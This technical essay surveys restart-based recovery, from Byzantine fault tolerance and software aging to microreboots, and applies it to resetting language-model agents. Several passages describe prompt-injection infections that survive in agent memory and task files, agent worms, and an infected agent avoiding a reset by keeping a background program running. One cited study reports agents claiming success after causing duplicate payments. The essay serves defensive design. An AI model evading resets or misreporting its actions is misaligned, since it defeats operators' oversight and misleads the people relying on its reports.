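A group of four needs three machines to make progress. If one is compromised and silent while a healthy one reboots, only two are left, and the service stops until the reboot is over. Zhao estimates how long the service would be down if the compromised machine were equally likely to be in any position in the recovery order. On average, 1.5 healthy machines would reboot before it. If the window is 210 seconds and each recovery takes 40 seconds, the service is down for 60 seconds, or 29% of the time. With 10-second recoveries, this falls to 7%.

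To shorten the recoveries, Zhao keeps a pool of clean standby machines. In each round, f of them receive the current data and replace f active machines. The replaced machines then reboot and go through a more thorough cleaning without holding up the service. Zhao tested this with four active and four standby machines and a window of 70 seconds, enough for four 10-second recoveries and two 15-second key periods. For services with less than 1 megabyte of data, the number of requests a client could complete fell by 10% or less. The design assumes that attackers break into standby machines much less often than active ones. It also needs a trusted program to manage the pool, and Zhao did not build that program.

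Sousa and colleagues add machines to the active group instead. If up to f machines may be faulty and up to k may be recovering at the same time, their count for a service like Castro and Liskov's is

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

The reasoning is similar to that for the one-third limit. The service can't wait for more than n − f − k answers, because the faulty machines may stay silent and the recovering ones may be down. Any two groups of n − f − k machines share at least n − 2f − 2k machines. Up to f of these may be faulty, so the two groups are sure to share a healthy machine only if n is greater than 3f + 2k. With one machine recovering, the service needs six machines instead of four to tolerate one faulty machine, and nine to tolerate two.

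Adding triggered recovery to scheduled recovery also lengthens the schedule. Sousa and colleagues reserve time after each scheduled recovery for machines that the others suspect. In a group of six with f = k = 1, each scheduled slot has one reserve slot, so a full cycle takes 12 slots instead of six. At 43 seconds per slot, that is 8.6 minutes instead of 4.3. An intruder who stays quiet can therefore keep a machine for about twice as long, although one who attracts attention loses it sooner. The trade's value depends on which kind of intruder is more likely. Sousa and colleagues have in mind viruses, worms and other automatic attacks, which make little effort to hide.

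### The same flaw after every reboot

A reboot removes an intruder but leaves the weakness that let the intruder in. Rodrigues and Liskov, in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Long-Lived Systems* (2004), compare the window of vulnerability with an "attack window," the time that a given attack needs to compromise more than f machines. Regular recovery defeats the attack only if the attack window is longer than the window of vulnerability. Attacks that rely on unpredictable errors take a while because it is hard to trigger such errors on several machines together. But if every machine runs the same program, and a certain request always triggers the same bug, the attacker can send that request to all of them at once, and no reboot schedule is fast enough to stop the attack.

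Castro and Liskov acknowledge that replication brings little benefit if the machines tend to fail together. They recommend giving the machines different administrators, locations and configurations, and ideally different software. Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, in *BASE*, describe a way to reuse existing programs in a replicated service, which takes less work than writing the same service several times. But different programs can still share flaws. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog commentary on Castro and Liskov's work, notes that developers tend to make similar mistakes in similarly tricky places.

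An easier way to get variety is to alter one program automatically. Many attacks depend on details such as where a program keeps a value in memory. Pucella and Schneider explain in *Independence From Obfuscation* that copies that do the same job but differ in memory layout or instruction sequence are less likely to share a vulnerability. For example, an attack that overwrites a specific memory address may take over one copy but only crash another.

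Roeder and Schneider's *Proactive Obfuscation* (2010) combines this with scheduled restarts. Each time a server restarts, it runs a freshly altered version of the program that behaves as before. What an attacker has learned about the old version may then be useless, and the attacker has only until the next restart to work out the new one. They applied the method to a firewall and a storage service, each spread over several machines. Castro and Liskov had suggested something similar in 2000, noting that such alterations don't stop attackers for long by themselves but can work well when the attacker has little time. The method doesn't help against a mistake in what the program is meant to do, such as letting anyone reset a password, because every altered version will do the same.

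Only a corrected program fixes that kind of mistake, so the clean copy has to change from time to time. Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn in *Design for Recovery* that going back to an earlier release can bring back old security holes. Rebooting from a protected copy that nobody updates would bring them back every time. The physical switch that keeps intruders from changing the code also makes it harder for operators to update it.

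A machine can't recover if, for example, someone has broken into the building and swapped the disk that holds its clean code. Rodrigues and Liskov propose a management system that regularly sends each machine a fresh random number. The machine's secure chip signs and returns that number along with fingerprints of the running program and the copy on disk. If the copy on disk is wrong, the manager immediately replaces the machine with another. If only the running program is wrong, the chip restarts the machine, and the manager removes it if the problem keeps coming back. The manager waits much longer before removing a machine that doesn't reply. Otherwise, an attacker could flood healthy machines with traffic until the manager removed them, which would raise the share of compromised ones.

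The manager needs a list of the fingerprints to expect. To allow for updates, Rodrigues and Liskov have operators register the new program's fingerprint in advance, and the manager accepts both the old and new versions until a deadline. Roeder and Schneider's method would require a new entry for every machine at every restart.

### Agents have no common state to restore

Several parts of this procedure carry over to language-model agents. An operator can run the timer outside the agent, protect the clean image from the agent's tools, and replace the agent's keys at every reset. Running agents on different models would add some variety, since Papadopoulos and colleagues found that models differ in how easily they are infected.

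Fingerprints of code are less useful for agents, because an infection changes the text an agent reads, not its program or weights. In Rodrigues and Liskov's terms, this is an attack on data. Their probes shorten the window for attacks on code, but an attack on data alone can last until the next scheduled recovery, when the machine compares its data with the other machines' copies.

Agents generally can't make that comparison. Castro and Liskov's method requires machines that start in the same state and always produce the same result from the same operation. Two agents on a team, one repairing a login page and the other speeding up a database, will have different notes even if nobody has tampered with them, so a mismatch between their fingerprints isn't evidence of tampering.

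An operator could give several agents the same task and starting notes, at several times the cost of running one. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and small early differences can lead to different plans later. Two healthy agents may fix the same bug in different ways, so a client that waited for f + 1 identical answers might wait forever. The agents' notes would also diverge, and after an hour there would be no agreed version to give to an agent that had just been reset.

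Replicated services can cope with a little unpredictability. If an operation needs the time of day, the primary picks a value and all the machines agree to use it. But nearly everything an agent writes is unpredictable. If the primary agent supplied all of it, the others would only copy its text, along with any infection in it. They could instead judge whether the text was sound, but they would have to read it, and agents become infected by reading.

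## When does a planned restart pay for itself?

Every planned restart adds some overhead. Castro and Liskov's file service, for example, took 2 to 27% longer to finish its benchmark when its machines recovered on a schedule. Operators can only guess whether restarts are worth that overhead against an intruder who leaves no trace. The decision is easier for wear, because worn-out programs crash visibly, and operators can weigh the harm from crashes against the overhead of restarting.

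Operators also need to know how often to restart. Castelli and colleagues say that operators of the Patriot missile system ignored the advice they were given, but Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, in *Software Rejuvenation: Modeling and Analysis* (2004), report that the advice was incomplete. The troops were warned that a very long running time could spoil the system's aim, but not told how many hours counted as very long or that regular restarts would help.

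### How programs wear out

Engineers call this wear software aging. A program that keeps failing to release memory eventually runs out of it, and one that leaves a file locked keeps other programs waiting. Rounding errors also add up, so a clock that loses a ten-thousandth of a second every second is almost three seconds behind after eight hours.

Huang and colleagues tried rejuvenation on systems including one at AT&T that collected telephone billing data. They recommend restarting a server when it is least busy. A restart undoes the wear but leaves the bug in place, so the program begins to age again. It may also hide the bug, because a program that restarts every night may never fail in a way that helps anyone find the cause. Castelli and colleagues accept these drawbacks because companies hurry software to market and can't test it completely. Operators often can't fix the bug themselves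 because they don't have the source code.

Restarts help when a failure depends on temporary conditions, such as how much memory is free or which of two messages arrives first. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan cite a study of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers in which 70% of failures were of this kind. A restart doesn't help if a certain input always crashes the program, because that input will crash a fresh copy too.

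### Restart at once or never

Huang and colleagues describe an aging program as having four states. It starts out robust and later becomes "failure-probable", which means that it still works but can now fail. Then either it fails and the operators repair it, or they restart it before it fails. Both repair and restart make it robust again.

Wang and Machida (2024), in *A CTMDP Modeling for Multi-Stage Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, restate the model with these symbols:

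- β is the rate at which a robust program becomes fragile.
- λ is the rate at which a fragile program fails.
- δ is the rate at which operators restart a fragile program.
- μ_f and μ_r are the rates at which operators complete repairs and restarts.
- c_f and c_r are the costs of an hour of repair and an hour of restarting.

All the rates are constant, so the average wait for each event is one divided by its rate. A program that has been fragile for 100 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just become fragile.

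A cycle runs from one fresh start to the next. On average, the program spends 1/β hours robust and 1/(λ + δ) hours fragile. It then fails with probability λ/(λ + δ), and otherwise the operators restart it. Dividing the expected cost of a cycle by its expected length, and multiplying top and bottom by λ + δ, gives

cost per hour = (λc_f/μ_f + δc_r/μ_r) / ((λ + δ)/β + 1 + λ/μ_f + δ/μ_r)

Both the top and the bottom are linear in δ. As δ increases, a ratio of this kind either rises all the way or falls all the way, so it has no lowest point in between. The cheapest policy is therefore either to restart the program as soon as it becomes fragile or never to restart it. Restarting is cheaper if

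c_r < g × c_f, where g = λ(β + μ_r) / (λ(μ_f + β) + βμ_f)

(Wang and Machida give the same g but attach it to the other cost, which doesn't follow from the cost formula.)

In Trivedi and Vaidyanathan's figures, a server is robust for 240 hours on average and then fragile for another 720 before it fails. A repair takes 30 minutes and a restart takes 10. Without restarts, the server is down for 30 minutes in about 960 hours. If the operators restart it whenever it becomes fragile, they do so four times in that period, for 40 minutes of downtime. Restarting therefore increases downtime, so it pays only if a minute of planned downtime costs less than three-quarters as much as an unplanned one. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan assume that downtime costs $250 per hour for restarts and $5,000 per hour for failures. At those prices, restarts cost about $167 per 960 hours, compared with $2,500 for the repair.

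Wang and Machida add a second fragile stage, in which the program is more likely to fail than in the first. Operators can restart at the first fragile stage, wait for the second, or not restart at all. The faster a restart is compared with a repair, the earlier operators should restart to keep the program available as much of the time as possible.

### Finding the best interval

Operators can follow Huang and colleagues' rule only if they can tell when a program has become fragile. *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995) instead models restarts at fixed intervals and calculates the best interval. A timer can help even though each rate is constant, because a fresh program has to become fragile before it can fail, and the longer it has been running, the more likely it is to be fragile already.

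Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (2000), kept the visible fragile state but allowed failure times to follow any statistical pattern. The operators restart the program once it has been fragile for a time T. If F(T) is the probability that it fails before then, the cost is

cost per hour = (C_f F(T) + C_r (1 − F(T))) / (R + D_f F(T) + D_r (1 − F(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ (1 − F(t)) dt)

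C_f and C_r are the costs of one failure and one restart, D_f and D_r are their average downtimes, and R is the average time the program stays robust. The integral is the average time the program then runs before it fails or the operators restart it.

The best wait before a restart, T, depends on the failure rate, which measures how likely a running program is to fail in the next moment. If this rate increases with running time, there can be a single best T between zero and infinity. If it is constant or decreases, the best policy is to restart at once or never. In one of Dohi and colleagues' examples, repairs take twice as long as restarts and cost ten times as much per unit of time. The best wait is 30 time units when fragile programs last 480 units on average, and 369 units when they last 2,160.

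A simpler case shows how to derive the best restart interval. Suppose the program starts aging immediately, downtime is negligible, and we assign a loss of 10 to a failure and 1 to a restart. The program's lifetime follows a Weibull distribution, a standard model of wear, with shape 2 and scale 10 hours. The probability of surviving t hours is then e^(−(t/10)²), and the failure rate is t/50 per hour, or 2% per hour after one hour and 10% per hour after five.

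| Restart after | Chance of failing first | Average running time | Average cost per cycle | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1% | 1.00 h | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 hours | 4% | 1.97 h | 1.35 | 0.69 |
| 3.4 hours | 11% | 3.27 h | 1.98 | 0.61 |
| 5 hours | 22% | 4.61 h | 2.99 | 0.65 |
| 8 hours | 47% | 6.58 h | 5.25 | 0.80 |
| Never | 100% | 8.86 h | 10.00 | 1.13 |

The best interval is about 3.4 hours, which cuts the cost from 1.13 to 0.61 per hour. A failure costs 9 more than a restart, so running for another hour at time t adds an expected cost of about 9 × t/50. This is below the average cost per hour until 3.4 hours, so it is worth continuing until then, after which a restart is better. Waiting five hours costs only 7% more, so the interval doesn't need to be exact.

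With a constant failure rate, that comparison never changes. If the program had the same average lifetime of 8.86 hours but a constant failure rate, restarting it every 3.4 hours would raise the cost from 1.13 to 1.37. The restarted program would be just as likely to fail as the old one, so restarts would add to the cost without preventing failures. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that the failure rate settles at a constant level if no resources leak, and increases as leaks accumulate.

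In practice, operators have to estimate the failure pattern from experience. Dohi and colleagues offer a method that estimates the restart interval directly from a list of observed lifetimes. In their simulation, the estimate fluctuated until the list held about 50 failures. The method needs runs that end in failure, but a program restarted on schedule seldom runs long enough to fail.

### By the clock or by the gauge

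Grottke, Li and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server* (2006) that the speed of software aging varies with workload, so restarting at a fixed interval may not give the best results. In *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* (2005), Vaidyanathan and Trivedi sorted a Unix system's activity into several levels of workload, estimated how fast its resources ran down at each level, and calculated restart schedules from the results.

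Operators can instead use a monitor, such as Castelli and colleagues', and set how far in advance it warns them. In a cluster of servers, another machine can then take over the work before the restart.

Trivedi and Vaidyanathan compared timed restarts with restarts triggered by predicted failures in a mathematical model of server clusters, assuming that the monitor would predict 90% of failures. In clusters with one spare machine, timed restarts cut downtime by 26% and prediction cut it by 62%. In clusters that could tolerate more than one failure at a time, timed restarts cut downtime by 95 to 98% and prediction cut it by 85%. The best interval between timed restarts was 100 hours with one spare and about one hour with two. A likely explanation is that restarts cause almost no downtime when there is a second spare, so they can be frequent enough to prevent nearly all failures, while the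 monitor still misses one in ten.

The best interval also depends on what the operators want to minimize. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan model a server that slows down as it ages, so its queue fills up and it rejects requests. The interval that loses the fewest requests is much shorter than the one that keeps the server running for the most time. Waiting for the queue to empty before each restart reduces the losses further.

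### Saving the work first

A program that crashes partway through a long calculation also loses the work it has done so far. Programs limit this loss with checkpoints, which are copies of their working data on disk. In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation* (1996), Garg, Huang and colleagues proposed restarting right after a checkpoint.

Suppose a 20-hour calculation saves its data to a checkpoint every hour. A crash 50 minutes after a save loses 50 minutes of work on top of the time spent restarting, while a planned restart immediately after a save takes only the restart time. The checkpoint leaves out the state of the operating system, where the wear has built up, so the program continues in a fresh environment. Without checkpoints, the program would never finish if it restarted every 10 hours.

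Garg and colleagues compared failure patterns with the same average lifetime. With a constant failure rate, planned restarts only added their own duration to the job. The more the failures clustered around a particular age, the more time the restarts saved. Programs with planned restarts needed no more checkpoints than programs without them, and often fewer. Okamura and Dohi later compared schedules that place checkpoints between restarts with schedules that place restarts between checkpoints. They showed that uneven spacing keeps the system available for the most time if it also undergoes full maintenance at regular intervals.

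Restarting from a checkpoint works only if the fault lies outside the saved data. Data corruption is also a form of software aging, and a program that restarts from a corrupted checkpoint reloads the corruption.

### Aging in the software around language models

The programs that run language models can age in this literal sense. Santos, in *A comprehensive software aging analysis in LLMs-based systems*, found signs of growing memory use with the older models Pythia, OPT and GPT-Neo. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, tested serving engines, the programs that load a model onto a graphics processor and use it to answer requests. They ran the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 36 hours in each of six set-ups. These used an old or a new version of the vLLM engine, alone or inside NVIDIA's Triton server, or a basic server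 built with PyTorch.

| Set-up | Memory growth per hour | Over 30 days at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New vLLM engine, alone | 1.8 KB | 1 MB |
| New vLLM engine in Triton | 5.9 KB | 4 MB |
| Old vLLM engine, alone | 13 KB | 9 MB |
| PyTorch server, overloaded | 31 KB | 22 MB |
| PyTorch server, light load | 103 KB | 74 MB |
| Old vLLM engine in Triton | 157 KB | 113 MB |

Memory use grew in every set-up, but users would have noticed no slowdown. GPU memory showed no significant growth. All the set-ups ran the same model, yet their leak rates differed almost a hundredfold, so Cotroneo and Cukic attribute the leaks to the surrounding software. The exact rates are uncertain because each set-up was run only once. Even at the highest rate, an engine would take almost nine months to leak a gigabyte. On these figures, memory leaks alone hardly justify frequent restarts, although a 36-hour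 test could miss problems that develop more slowly.

Programs that language models write leak considerably more memory. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) had the Bolt platform generate four web services and ran each under load for 50 hours. Memory use grew in all four, and a service for storing credit card passwords grew the most, by about 1.5 gigabytes. Response times got longer in two services and shorter in the other two.

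*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 12 programs. Bolt wrote the same four services in JavaScript, ChatGPT wrote them in Python and Gemini wrote them in Rust. Over 48 hours, memory use increased significantly in 11 of the programs, by 1.3 to 4.4 megabytes per hour. Code reviews found that the programs never deleted some records and left temporary files behind after errors.

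Santos and colleagues compared three of the services ChatGPT wrote with similar Python programs written by people. Memory use grew faster with the human-written program in every case. For the image converter, it grew by 8.2 megabytes per hour with the human-written program and 3.7 with ChatGPT's. The comparison is rough because the programs differed in design and the researchers measured memory use on the whole server.

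All these results concern software that runs a model or that a model wrote, so they provide no evidence about the model's own behavior, such as an agent's tendency to lose track of its instructions during a long task.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

An attacker may be able to speed up wear. If a service never deletes its records, someone can fill its memory by sending it new ones. Cotroneo and Cukic leave open whether particular requests can accelerate the leaks in serving engines. If they can, past measurements won't predict when an engine will fail, and an attacker could also cause restarts triggered by a gauge reading.

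Break-ins fit the cost model even less well, because the model assumes that operators notice each failure and start repairing it immediately. Under the model, scheduled restarts would be a waste of money if break-ins happened at random and at a constant rate, since a fresh machine would be as easy to break into as an old one. But a hidden intruder can do damage until the next restart, so if break-ins are rare, halving the interval between restarts roughly halves the average intruder's stay. Castro and Liskov's schedule is therefore useful even if their machines don't age.

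Real attackers don't strike at random, however. The best interval in the example was 3.4 hours because few programs fail that early, but an attacker who knows the schedule can break in just after each restart and control the machine for almost the full 3.4 hours. With a one-hour interval, the same attacker would break in every hour and still control the machine nearly all the time. Shorter intervals help only if the attacker needs a while to get back in. Operators can't learn how long that takes from a record of past crashes, and the attacker can shorten it by preparing the next break-in ahead of time.

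## Can a restart be confined to the faulty part?

Castro and Liskov's recoveries reboot a whole machine, and the cost models for software aging assume a restart of the whole program, but often only a small part is faulty. A microreboot restarts one component while the rest of the program keeps running. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) tested this on an auction website. Restarting the server program took 19 seconds, during which nobody could use the site. Restarting only the component that registers new users took 0.6 seconds, and visitors could keep browsing and bidding in the meantime.

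### Software that is always ready to crash

A component can restart alone only if its sudden disappearance does no damage elsewhere. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes building entire services from such components. A crash-only program has no shutdown procedure. Operators stop it by crashing it, and it starts by recovering from the crash. Programs have to survive crashes anyway, and recovery code that runs at every start gets more testing than code that runs only in emergencies. Crashing can also save time. In an informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but 48 seconds to come back after a crash. The switch that stops a component sits outside it and uses none of its code, so a component that hangs can't prevent its own restart.

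Important data must survive a crash, so crash-only components keep it in separate stores. The auction site keeps accounts and bids in a database, and a visitor's login and selections in a session store. After a crash, the component only has to restart, and the database undoes any update that the crash interrupted.

A crashed component may also leave behind memory, open files or locks that nothing else can use. Candea and Fox therefore have components lease these resources, and a lease expires unless the component renews it.

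Finally, other components must be able to handle a missing answer. Every call has a time limit, after which the caller treats the other component as failed. Each request contains everything a fresh copy of the component needs to carry it out, along with an expiry time and a mark showing whether it is idempotent. An idempotent request has the same effect whether the component carries it out once or twice. For example, setting a price to $50 is idempotent, but raising it by $50 isn't.

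### One failed request

Suppose a visitor to the auction site asks for the list of categories, and a bug in the component that produces it causes an error.

1. **Detection:** A monitor finds an error code, or a word such as "failed", in the page that comes back. It reports the page's address to a recovery manager, a separate program that decides what to restart.
2. **Choice:** The manager looks up which components handle that address and adds a point to each one's score. When a component's score passes a threshold, the manager restarts it.
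3. **Restart:** The server destroys every copy of the component, stops the work in progress inside them, frees their resources and creates new copies. For the category list, this takes 0.4 seconds.
4. **Retry:** During the restart, a placeholder stands in for the component. If an idempotent request reaches the placeholder, the server tells the visitor's browser to try again in two seconds, and the second attempt reaches the new copy.

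Retries hid about half of the failures that a restart would have caused. The rest were requests already inside the system when the restart began, and a 0.2-second pause before the restart let some of these finish. For the category list, failures fell from 20 to 8 with retries, and to zero with retries and the pause.

Some components hold direct references to each other and have to restart together. The auction site has one such group of five components, which takes 0.8 seconds to restart. Today's large services are much more interdependent. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) used records from Alibaba to show that restarting one service affects a median of 8 services and as many as 177. The connections also change while the system runs, so Bindschaedler uses live traffic to calculate which services must restart together.

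### When the small restart doesn't help

The manager may have picked the wrong component, or the damage may have spread. If requests keep failing, it restarts progressively larger parts.

| Part restarted | Time |
| --- | --- |
| One component | 0.4–0.6 s |
| Group of five components | 0.8 s |
| Web pages' component | 1.0 s |
| Whole auction application | 7.7 s |
| Server process | 19.1 s |

After that, the manager reboots the operating system. If this fails too, it alerts a person. It also alerts a person if the same failures keep returning, since it might otherwise restart things forever.

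Candea and colleagues consider the time lost on unsuccessful small restarts negligible. This is true of the first step, but when only a process restart can cure a fault, recovery may first go through all the earlier steps, which together take about nine and a half seconds. That increases recovery time by half, not counting the time needed to check whether each step has worked. A better first guess about what to restart can reduce this delay. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) describes a manager for a satellite ground station that maps how faults spread by deliberately injecting some and observing which components fail.

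### What the auction site lost

Candea and colleagues compared the two kinds of restart by running the site with 500 simulated users and injecting three faults, ten minutes apart. They counted failed requests and lost user actions. An action, such as placing a bid, takes several requests, and if one fails, all of them count as failed.

| Average per recovery | Process restart | Microreboot |
| --- | --- | --- |
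| Failed requests | 3,917 | 78 |
| Lost user actions | 1,034 | 11 |

Part of this difference arose because the test stored sessions inside the server process, so a process restart erased everyone's logins and selections, while a microreboot preserved them. Keeping sessions on other machines would have saved some of the lost actions, but it raised the average response time from about 15 to 28 milliseconds.

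The researchers also tried 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data. Restarting a component or the web part got the site working again after 17 of them. Two faults disappeared without a restart, and in another case the session store detected the damaged data and discarded it. Five faults, such as memory leaks outside the application, required a restart of the server process or the operating system. The last fault damaged the database, whose tables had to be repaired. Because no published survey of real faults existed, the researchers chose the 26 faults on the advice of colleagues in industry, so the results don't show what share of real failures a microreboot would cure.

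### Wrong data outlives the restart

Getting the site working again didn't always make its data correct. Suppose a fault swaps two users' identities, and the site records one person's bid under the other's name. A microreboot stops further mistakes, but the false bid stays in the database, where the restarted component will read it. Restarting the whole server doesn't remove the bid either. For most of the faults in which the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong value, someone had to correct the database by hand.

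A restart fixes a component by discarding its state, but a durable store is meant to keep state through restarts. The more data an application moves into such stores, the less a restart can clean. A store can detect accidental damage with a checksum, a number calculated from the data. But if a faulty component submits the wrong amount for a bid, the store calculates a valid checksum for the wrong amount. The researchers could detect such errors only by sending every request to a second, healthy copy of the site and comparing the answers.

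Deliberate attacks are a further problem, and Candea and Fox say their design doesn't handle Byzantine faults. The recovery manager acts on failed requests, which a careful intruder avoids causing. It also stops widening the restart once the failures stop, even if the intruder has already moved to another component.

### Restarting on weak evidence

Fifty microreboots cause 50 × 78 = 3,900 failed requests, about as many as one process restart. The manager could therefore microreboot 49 healthy components before the faulty one, a false-alarm rate of 98%, and do no worse than a single process restart that fixed the fault. It could also take up to 53.5 seconds to notice a fault before microrebooting and still lose fewer requests than if it had restarted the process immediately. Both margins would be smaller if the sessions had been stored on other machines, because process restarts would then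 have lost fewer requests.

It makes sense to restart the component most likely to be faulty while the investigation continues, because waiting to be certain can cause more requests to fail than the restart does. In one test, 102 requests failed in the first second after a fault appeared, compared with 78 in an average microreboot.

If restarts cause less disruption, it also makes sense to schedule preventive ones more often. When memory ran low, Candea and colleagues had a program restart components one by one, starting with those that had released the most memory in the past. Over 30 minutes, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when they restarted the whole process.

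### Restarting part of an agent

Some agent systems can already restart only the part that failed. Anthropic describes a service that separates an agent into a log of everything that has happened, a program that calls the model, and a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent runs code and edits files). If the sandbox fails, the model receives an error, as it would from any failed tool, and can request a new sandbox. If the program crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event. In an earlier version, all three shared one container, so a container failure destroyed the session.

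The log has the same role as the auction site's database, and the same weakness. Continuing from the last event works after a crash, but if the conversation has been contaminated, the new copy reads the contamination back in. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) instead proposes discarding the conversation and restarting a sub-agent from its last accepted checkpoint, giving it outside evidence of what went wrong and a narrower task. Any sub-agents that depend on its work restart too, and if the whole team shares state that can't be separated, the whole team restarts. After a set number of restarts, such as three, the problem goes to a supervisor and eventually to a person.

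Restarting a faulty sub-agent does not correct work that other agents have already based on its output. Suppose one sub-agent looks up a wrong price and another sends a customer a quote based on it. Restarting the first sub-agent may produce the right price, but the customer still has the wrong quote. *DART* (2026) therefore checks that no completed work depends on a sub-agent's output before rolling that sub-agent back.

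*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) requires repairs to escalate from retrying a step to patching it to replanning the task, without skipping a level. This suits ordinary errors, where the smallest repair may be enough, but it suits infections less well because each failed repair gives the infected agent more time to send messages.

The timing of a restart raises a similar conflict. *TenonAgent* (2026) saves memory by discarding idle sandboxes, but only between actions. Before it discards one, the last action's outcome must be on record, the task's progress must be stored elsewhere, and files worth keeping must be in designated folders. It leaves the sandbox alone if the agent depends on a program running in the background. This protects useful work, but an infected agent could avoid a restart by keeping such a program running. A reset meant to remove an infection needs Candea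 and Fox's external switch, which works whether or not the agent is ready.

### Sending the same payment twice

The auction site was an easy case for retries because more than half of its requests only read or searched for information, and only 10% updated the database. An agent that crashes while reading a database can also just read it again. But if it crashes just after sending a payment, its record may contain the request without a result. The customer may then be charged twice if the agent sends the payment again, or the payment may never go through if it doesn't.

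A common remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given label only once and answers any repeat with the original result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and the approximate time.

The key prevents a repeat only if it stays the same when the agent retries. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a restored agent may word its request differently or invent a new reference number, even with the model's randomness turned off, because rounding differences can change its output. The service then treats the retry as a new payment. A malicious service could exploit this by making the agent crash after a payment goes through. None of the 12 agent frameworks the paper surveys guarantees that a tool carries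 out each action exactly once. A safer design would save the exact request and its key before sending the request, and have ordinary software resend that copy instead of asking the model to write it again.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle uncertain outcomes without a restart. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, while a hidden ledger recorded what really happened. The six frontier models did well when they could check the outcome immediately, but badly when they couldn't.

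| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
| --- | --- |
| Service carried it out, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| Request was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| Network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the second case, the agent checks, finds nothing and resends the request, and then the original arrives. Checking can't solve this in general, because a delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it arrives. Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. When delays ranged up to two hours, an agent that waited an hour before checking completed the task without duplicates only 84% of the time. When a request arrives twice, the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

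Keys helped much more, cutting the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4% when every service accepted them. In the original set-up, billing accepted keys, but email didn't. Agents also rarely noticed their mistakes, reporting success in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate. These agents still had their context, so a restarted agent without a record of its attempts would probably do worse.

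Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested crashes and repeated requests. The full system recorded each action before sending it, attached a key and, after a crash, asked the receiving service whether the action had taken effect. It caused no duplicates in 200 trials, while three simpler systems each caused 117. Without that check after a crash, the keys still prevented duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action, the system couldn't tell whether the action had happened. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest one. Xu used model outputs recorded in advance, so the trials didn't test agents that reword their requests after a restart.

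Some actions can't be made safe in this way. Bindschaedler separates actions that software can repeat, actions it can reverse, actions that need a specific remedy, and irreversible ones, which require a person's approval. A refund can make up for a double charge, but nobody can unsend an email. Restarting on weak suspicion therefore does the least harm when the sub-agent only reads. If a suspected sub-agent handles payments, the operator can still stop it at once, but before a fresh agent takes over, the operator should check with the payment service which payments went through.

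## What does resetting a language-model agent actually clean?

An operator who replaces a suspect agent with a fresh one has to decide which state to clear. Rebooting a web server clears its working memory but leaves the disk alone, and operators know roughly what is on the disk. An agent's state is spread over more places, many of them plain text files that the agent can edit, and the most common resets clear only one or two of these places.

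### An inventory of agent state

Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, keep their lasting state in workspace files. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), these files load at the start of a session, and the agent can update them. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a personal assistant with two such files. The surrounding program adds the memory file to the agent's instructions at every new session. It also wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to carry out tasks that the agent wrote for itself in the second file. If an operator empties only the memory file, the agent will read its old text in the task file the next time it wakes, within 30 minutes by default.

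Agents, automatic summarizers, administrators and programs that copy files in from elsewhere all write to such files, according to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026). The paper lists daily notes, scripts, cached summaries and shared message logs among the persistent carriers.

| Part | Who can write to it | What restores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Whoever trains the model | Reloading the model from the clean image |
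| Instruction and settings files | The operator, add-ons and often the agent | Copying the files from the clean image |
| Context | The agent and anyone whose text it reads | Starting a new session |
| Memory | The agent, summarizers and syncing programs | Emptying it, or returning to a copy from before the infection |
| Tool registrations | The operator, plugins and sometimes other agents | Clearing the list and registering the tools again |
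| Credentials | The operator and the service that issues them | Revoking them and issuing new ones |
| Workspace | The agent, its teammates and any program they run | Rebuilding it from a trusted copy |
| Other agents' contexts | Those agents and anyone who sends them messages | Resetting those agents as well |
| Outside services | The agent, through its tools, and other users | Repairs at the service itself |

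Text left over from a session does harm only if something reads it. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) distinguishes the state that outlives a session from the portion that a later session loads into its context. A poisoned document can sit in an archive for a year without affecting the agent, until a search retrieves it. Operators can therefore clean the store, as a reset does, or restrict what the agent reads back from it.

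Credentials work independently of the agent's context, so clearing the context doesn't revoke them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, describes credentials as durable authority over outside resources, distinct from memory. The survey found almost no work on making tokens expire once the agent no longer needs them.

### Resets from weakest to strongest

"Reset" can mean anything from a sentence typed into a chat to a new machine. The table below ranks the main kinds of reset by how much they restore.

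| Reset | What it restores | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model to disregard something | Nothing | Everything, including the text in question |
| Trimming or summarizing the context | Part of the context | Whatever the trimmed version keeps, and all stored state |
| Starting a new session | The context | Files, memory, tool registrations and credentials |
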